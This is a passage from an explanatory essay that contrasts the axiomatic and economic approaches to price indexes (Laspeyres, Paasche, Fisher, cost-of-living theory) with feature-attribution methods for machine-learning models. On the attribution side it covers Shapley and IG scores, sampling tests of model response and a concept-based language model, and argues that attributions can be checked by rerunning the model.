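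The test in *Matryoshka attribution* can't show whether completeness helps, because it uses only the ranking of the scores. Multiplying all the scores by the same number can make them complete, and if that number is positive, the ranking stays the same. For x₁²x₂ at (1, 1), gradient × input gives (2, 1). Dividing by 3 makes the scores add up to the output of 1 and gives the same scores as IG, (⅔, ⅓).

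How well a method predicts the model's behavior depends more on the type of task than on which axioms the method satisfies. For small changes near the input, the gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes worked where SHAP and IG did not, though none was reliable and all failed on images. In the coding tests, Shapley-based scores correctly gave almost nothing to irrelevant material, which is the case the dummy axiom directly addresses. Completeness is similarly useful for dividing the whole difference between two outputs among the inputs, but checking that the scores add up to that difference can't show whether each score is right.

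## What can support trust where axioms cannot?

Economists could defend several price indexes using lists of tests but had no agreed way to choose between them, so they looked for other kinds of argument. Diewert distinguishes four approaches: pricing a fixed basket, passing tests, treating price changes as a statistical sample, and modelling how consumers behave. In the last, called the economic approach, economists first define what an index should measure and then work out which formulas equal or approximate that quantity.

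### A target for price indexes

The Russian economist Konüs defined the target in 1924. A cost-of-living index compares the least that a household must spend to reach the same standard of living at two sets of prices. Diewert (2021), in *The Economic Approach to Index Number Theory*, assumes that the household has consistent preferences, described by a utility function f(q) that gives a higher number to a basket the household likes better. He also assumes that the household always reaches its standard of living as cheaply as it can. If C(u, p) is the lowest cost of reaching utility level u at prices p, the index is

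C(u, p¹) / C(u, p⁰)

Nobody can observe this ratio directly, but the Laspeyres and Paasche indexes bound it. Suppose u is the household's standard of living in period 0. The household could reach u again in period 1 by buying its old basket, but a cheaper basket might do as well. The Laspeyres index is therefore at least as high as the true index for u. By the same reasoning, the Paasche index is no higher than the true index for the standard of living in period 1.

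The two limits apply to different standards of living, so they don't bound the same index. But Konüs proved that at some standard between those two, the true index lies between Laspeyres and Paasche. For the tea and coffee household, that index is between 1.286 and 1.5.

The theory is simpler if preferences are homothetic, meaning that (with a suitable scale for utility) doubling every quantity doubles utility. Spending then splits into c(p) × f(q), where c(p) is the cost of one unit of utility and f(q) is the utility of the quantities bought. The true index is c(p¹)/c(p⁰) for every standard of living, and it must lie between the Paasche and Laspeyres indexes. Eichhorn's proof that no such split exists doesn't apply here, because the household chooses its quantities in response to prices.

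### When the Fisher index is exactly right

Suppose the household's utility function is

f(q) = √(Σᵢ Σₖ aᵢₖqᵢqₖ), with aᵢₖ = aₖᵢ

Diewert proves that the Fisher index then equals the true cost-of-living index. A household that gets the most utility for its money buys quantities at which prices are proportional to the utility of one more unit of each good. For this function, that condition is

pᵢᵗ / (pᵗ·qᵗ) = Σₖ aᵢₖqₖᵗ / f(qᵗ)²

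We can multiply each good's equation by the quantity bought in the other period and add up the results. Let B = Σᵢ Σₖ aᵢₖqᵢ⁰qₖ¹. Then

p⁰·q¹ / p⁰·q⁰ = B / f(q⁰)²

p¹·q⁰ / p¹·q¹ = B / f(q¹)²

B is the same in both lines because aᵢₖ = aₖᵢ, so dividing the first line by the second removes it. The left side becomes the square of the Fisher quantity index, and the right side becomes the square of f(q¹)/f(q⁰). The Fisher quantity index therefore equals the ratio of utilities, and dividing the change in spending by it gives c(p¹)/c(p⁰), which is the Fisher price index.

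The tea and coffee purchases fit this theory if the utility of x units of tea and y units of coffee is √(x² + 16xy + y²). A household with these preferences buys equal amounts when the prices are equal, and 4 units of tea for every 10 of coffee when tea costs twice as much. Its utility falls from 42.4 to 27.5 between the two periods. Getting back to 42.4 at the new prices would cost at least 27.77, for 6.17 units of tea and 15.43 of coffee. The household originally spent 20, so the true index is 27.77/20 = 1.389, the same as the Fisher index. The old basket would cost 30 at the new prices, so the Laspeyres index is 30/20 = 1.5, which overstates the rise because it doesn't account for the switch to coffee.

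The Fisher formula is right whatever the coefficients aᵢₖ are, so nobody has to estimate them. But the purchases don't show that the household has such preferences. Other homothetic preferences would lead to the same two baskets, and under them the true index could be anywhere from 1.286 to 1.5.

The economic approach doesn't select a single formula either. The Törnqvist and Walsh indexes are exactly right for other flexible utility or cost functions, and in 1976 Diewert called all such indexes "superlative".

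Other approaches lead to some of the same formulas. In a basket approach, the Fisher index is, under mild conditions, the only evenly weighted average of Laspeyres and Paasche that passes time reversal. In his 1967 statistical approach, Henri Theil imagined drawing price changes at random so that every dollar of spending had an equal chance of selection. For tea and coffee, the average logarithmic change gives an index of 1.414 with period 0 spending and 1.361 with period 1 spending. Averaging the two logarithms gives the Törnqvist index, 1.387.

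This agreement is better evidence for the superlative indexes than a long list of passed tests, because the arguments are based on different ideas of what an index is for. The arguments aren't fully independent, though, because the basket and sampling arguments both depend on the assumption that the two periods deserve equal weight, which is also the idea behind several of the tests.

### Tests that lose their justification

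The economic approach also conflicts with the quantity and price reversal tests, as Diewert notes. If the two periods swapped baskets, the tea and coffee household would buy 4 units of tea when tea costs 1, and 10 when it costs 2. The Laspeyres index would be 18/14 = 1.286 and the Paasche index 30/20 = 1.5. Paasche can't exceed Laspeyres under homothetic preferences, so no household with fixed homothetic preferences would make these purchases. Quantity reversal therefore requires a particular answer for data that the theory rules out, and so does price reversal.

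The Fisher index passes both tests anyway, but its uniqueness proof carries less weight if an acceptable index need not pass them.

Factor reversal requires one formula to work for both prices and quantities. Paul Samuelson and Subramanian Swamy objected in 1974 that the price function c(p) and the quantity function f(q) have to match each other but need not have the same form. In the example, utility is √(x² + 16xy + y²), while the matching cost of a unit of utility at tea price r and coffee price s has a different form, √((16rs − r² − s²)/63).

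### How realistic is the household?

The main objection to the economic approach is that real households may not have consistent preferences, let alone satisfy them at the lowest cost. Diewert replies that people tend to buy less of a product when its price rises a lot, and that the theory formalises this tendency, though he accepts that the resulting measures are imperfect. His reply supports some allowance for substitution, but it doesn't show that the quadratic function, or any other, describes a real household.

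The assumption of homothetic preferences is harder to defend. It implies that a household whose income doubles will buy twice as much of everything, from bread to foreign holidays, and the evidence contradicts this. Diewert thinks the assumption is probably acceptable within a narrow group of products. But for consumption as a whole, the cost of living can rise by different amounts for rich and poor households facing the same prices.

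The basic theory also treats purchases as consumption, which is inaccurate when households stock up during sales. Diewert therefore advises against applying the theory to very short periods and suggests a month or a quarter for individual households.

Chain drift can occur even with a formula that is exactly right in theory, because the theory assumes fixed preferences. When the price of tea returned to 1, the household in the earlier example bought 16 units of tea and 10 of coffee. With the preferences above, it would have bought equal amounts, and the chained Fisher index would have returned to 1. The drift shows that the purchases don't fit the model, perhaps because the household was restocking. The economic approach still requires judgement, but its assumptions are claims about behaviour, which evidence can contradict.

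### How statistical agencies choose

Statistical agencies have to publish figures on time, for users with different needs, and the index that is best in theory may need data that don't exist yet. Three common questions have different answers:

| Question | Suitable index | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| What would the old basket cost now? | Laspeyres | It prices that basket exactly |
| How much more must people spend to live as well as before? | Fisher, Törnqvist or Walsh | They allow for substitution |
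| How fast are prices rising this month? | Lowe | It needs current prices but only past spending |

The European Union's Harmonised Index of Consumer Prices is a Lowe-type index. The European Central Bank uses it for its 2% inflation target, so it needs monthly figures that arrive quickly and are comparable across countries. The index measures changes in prices rather than the cost of a standard of living. That is reasonable for this purpose, because nobody has to decide what European households prefer. The basic method dates to 1823, when Joseph Lowe proposed that the British government price a representative basket. Diewert notes that Lowe wanted the basket updated every five years.

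In the United States, the chained CPI comes closer to the cost-of-living target than the CPI-U, but the Bureau of Labor Statistics has to revise it as spending data arrive, which it doesn't have to do for the CPI-U. Congress has tied federal income-tax brackets to the chained CPI since 2018, but it ties Social Security pensions to a close relative of the CPI-U. The tax authorities have to set the brackets before the chained figures are final, so they use preliminary ones.

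These choices also have winners and losers. Linking tax brackets to the chained CPI increases tax revenue over time because that index usually rises more slowly. Economists can use theory to judge which index better measures the cost of living, but not to settle whether taxpayers or the government should gain from the difference.

Eurostat and the Bureau publish detailed accounts of their methods, and the Bureau publishes several indexes side by side, so readers can see how much the result depends on the formula. A politician can still quote the most convenient figure, but readers can easily detect the selection. Someone who receives a single attribution, with no baseline and no alternative, can't make these checks.

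### Asking the model directly

For feature attribution, the equivalent step is to name the end-task and then measure the answer. In the experiment by Bilodeau and colleagues, this took 20 altered copies of the input per feature, or 200 model runs for ten features. Their SHAP scores for tabular data, which seldom beat guessing, used 100 background examples and 500 sampled groups of features, or up to 50,000 runs per input. The comparison favored the 20 runs per feature because they also defined the correct answers, but a user with the same question could have made the same runs.

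Twenty runs could still miss a response that occurs only between the tested values. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore designed a test whose reliability they could prove. Suppose a user wants to know whether raising a feature by up to δ can raise the output by at least ε, or never raises it at all. The test needs a limit L on the model's steepness, so that moving the feature by some distance never changes the output by more than L times that distance. It has three steps:

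1. Choose n values of the feature at random between its current value and δ above it.
2. Run the model on each value and keep the other features fixed.
3. Report a response if any run gives a higher output than the original input.

If raising the feature never raises the output, the test never reports a response, so its specificity is 1. If the output does rise by ε somewhere, it can't fall back to its original level within a distance of ε/L on either side, because the model isn't steep enough. This leaves a stretch of length 2ε/L where the output is higher than before. A random value lands in that stretch with probability 2ε/(Lδ), and the probability that at least one of n values does so is

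sensitivity = 1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

The paper's main text describes step 3 with a threshold of ε instead of any increase. The formula holds only for the version given here, from the paper's appendix.

For example, suppose L = 1 and the user wants to detect a 0.01 rise in output when the feature rises by up to 0.05. Each run has a 40% chance of finding the response, so five runs have a 92% chance. The formula overestimates the chance if the response occurs only at the very top of the range, because half of the stretch then lies outside the range. In that case, each run has a 20% chance, and the user needs 11 runs to exceed 90%.

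The number of runs needed grows quickly when several features can change together. With p features, the chance per run is (2ε/(Lδ))ᵖ, or about 1 in 9,500 for ten features in the same example. Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that a sensitivity above 90% takes roughly 20,000 runs, but their formula gives 88% for 20,000 runs and requires about 22,000 for 90%. Each additional feature multiplies the number of runs by 2.5, so 20 features would need about 210 million. If the response occurs only when all the features are near the top of their ranges, ten features would need about 22 million.

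A second theorem shows that, in the worst case, the number of model runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features, even for methods that also use the model's gradients. With ten features, any method that makes no further assumptions about the model needs at least 922 runs to reach 90% sensitivity without false alarms. Faster methods exist, such as learning which parts of an image to blur to change the prediction, but Bilodeau and colleagues say it is unclear for which end-tasks these provably work.

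A more precise question can take far fewer model runs to answer. Bilodeau and colleagues suggest that the ten features might be the pixels of a watermark. Checking every combination of small changes to those pixels takes thousands of runs. But a user who only wants to know how removing the whole watermark affects the output needs two runs, one with the watermark and one without.

The limit L is the weakest part of the guarantee, because users may not know how steep their model is. If L is 10 instead of 1, the test needs 57 runs for a single feature instead of 5. A wrong limit can make users too confident that there is no response, but it can't cause a false alarm, because the test reports only responses measured during its runs. The impossibility theorem still applies to SHAP and IG under the same limit.

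### Training the model to make the test valid

Even a direct run is informative only if it meets the validity condition, which Madsen and colleagues tried to guarantee during training. Their language model, Steerling-8B, learns by filling in blanks in text. For each piece of text, training sets a probability between 0 and 1 and blanks out each token (a word or part of a word) with that probability. The model therefore learns from texts with few blanks, many blanks and nothing but blanks, so an input with a missing word is no longer unusual.

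The score for a token is the fall in the model's preference for its output when a blank replaces that token:

αᵢ = ℓ(x) − ℓ(x with token i blank)

where ℓ is the number that the model assigns to the output before converting it to a probability. For one token at a time, agreement is guaranteed because the score is the measured effect. Training is supposed to provide validity.

These scores don't satisfy completeness. They can give two interacting words full credit each, as with the scores of (1, 1) for x₁x₂, so they can't predict the effect of removing both. A user who wants to know that effect can blank out both words together, and the model's training covers that input too.

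Steerling-8B also attributes its outputs to human-readable concepts, from a library of more than 33,000. Just before the output layer, the model represents its prediction as a sum:

ℓ = Σ φ_c + ρ

Here φ_c is the contribution of concept c, and ρ is the part that no concept accounts for. Because the model adds these terms, removing one changes ℓ by exactly the value of that term. This recreates the linear case, in which the axioms are enough for agreement. However, the sum doesn't explain how the model calculated the concepts from the text. Concept names can also be misleading. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a concept labelled "sports" that also carries information about gender, which makes the label incomplete even though the concept's contribution is correct.

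Steerling-8B was trained on 1.2 trillion tokens, followed by 150 billion tokens with more code and mathematics. Its average benchmark performance came within about 10% of that of similarly sized open models, which used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. The concept layer takes up 4% of the model's parameters. In experiments across a thousandfold range of computing power, the layer reduced performance only slightly, and the reduction did not grow with scale, while the developers' measures of interpretability improved.

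These results are strong evidence that such a model need not be much less capable, but weaker evidence that its explanations help users. The interpretability measures include how accurately the model predicts concepts and how much of its output passes through them, which doesn't establish that someone reading the scores would correctly predict the model's behaviour. The method also has to be part of training, so a lender whose model has never seen missing values can't obtain validity just by choosing a better attribution formula. Madsen and colleagues say that fine-tuning an existing model can provide similar but weaker guarantees.

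### A checklist for attributions

Sarpong and Commey take a less demanding approach in their July 2026 survey. They argue that every attribution depends on mathematical choices that users rarely see, and they propose that studies report ten items:

- About the question: the model and the output being explained; what counts as a feature and how the scores are displayed; and the baseline.
- About the method: how it represents absent features; which path or sampling scheme it uses; which axioms it satisfies and which it doesn't; and the size of any approximation or random error.
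- About the evidence: the result of a randomisation check; a measure of faithfulness and one of stability; and the known weaknesses that apply.

Sarpong and Commey's checklist serves the same purpose as a statistical agency's account of its methods. With it, other researchers can reproduce the scores, and readers can tell whether two studies disagree or only measured different things. Axioms are a modest but useful item on the list because they help describe a method. Sarpong and Commey offer the checklist as a proposal and say that it isn't an agreed standard.

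None of the ten items covers what decision the scores will inform, so a study could complete the whole checklist and still use a method that is wrong for its end-task. Good reporting also doesn't guarantee accuracy. In one of Sarpong and Commey's own examples, the SHAP scores for a model that predicts the probability of loan default have an infidelity of 0.012. Infidelity is an average squared error, so the typical error in the predicted change is √0.012, or about 11 percentage points. The report satisfies the checklist, but that error would be large for many lending decisions.

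### What can be checked

The main difference between the two fields is that a model can be run again. Economists can't rerun last year for a household with the same tastes but this year's prices, and they can't observe its standard of living as a number. They therefore can't observe the true cost-of-living index and have to rely on bounds, tests and assumptions about behaviour. Someone with access to a model can change one input, keep the others fixed and see the new output. If an attribution implies that raising an applicant's income would raise the score, they can check with a few runs.

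Axioms are therefore better justified in price measurement, where no experiment can reveal the target. In attribution, people often use axioms in place of experiments they could have run. Sundararajan and colleagues' worry about unnatural images is a reason to design better experiments, such as ones that make small changes to the input or train the model with missing inputs.

The contrast has limits. Some questions about prices have observable answers, such as what last year's basket costs today. And many people who depend on attributions can't run the model. A rejected applicant sees only the lender's letter, so the lender or a regulator would have to check the attribution.

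A defender of axioms could reply that this treats an attribution as a prediction, when it is a way of dividing credit. For x₁x₂, more runs of the model cannot show whether each feature contributed ½ or 1, because "contribution" has no fixed meaning when features work only together. Someone has to adopt a convention, and axioms are a good way to choose and explain one. Sarpong and Commey similarly hold that asking which of two conflicting attributions is correct usually amounts to asking which axioms one prefers.

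The reply is right about dividing a sum. If an insurer must split a premium among risk factors, or a company must share a payment among data suppliers, the amounts have to add up to the total and similar cases need similar treatment. No experiment can determine a fair split, but people can reasonably debate the axioms.

But a convention doesn't make the conclusions people draw from it true. Suppose a government uses the Fisher index to raise a pension from 20 to 27.77. That may be a reasonable way to share the cost of inflation, but it would be false to tell the pensioner that the money still buys 10 units of tea and 10 of coffee, which now cost 30. Similarly, a lender can use the Shapley value to divide a score among an applicant's circumstances and defend the division by its axioms. If the lender then tells the applicant that improving the factor with the largest share would raise the score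 most, that is a claim about the model, and the lender can check it by changing each factor and rerunning the model.
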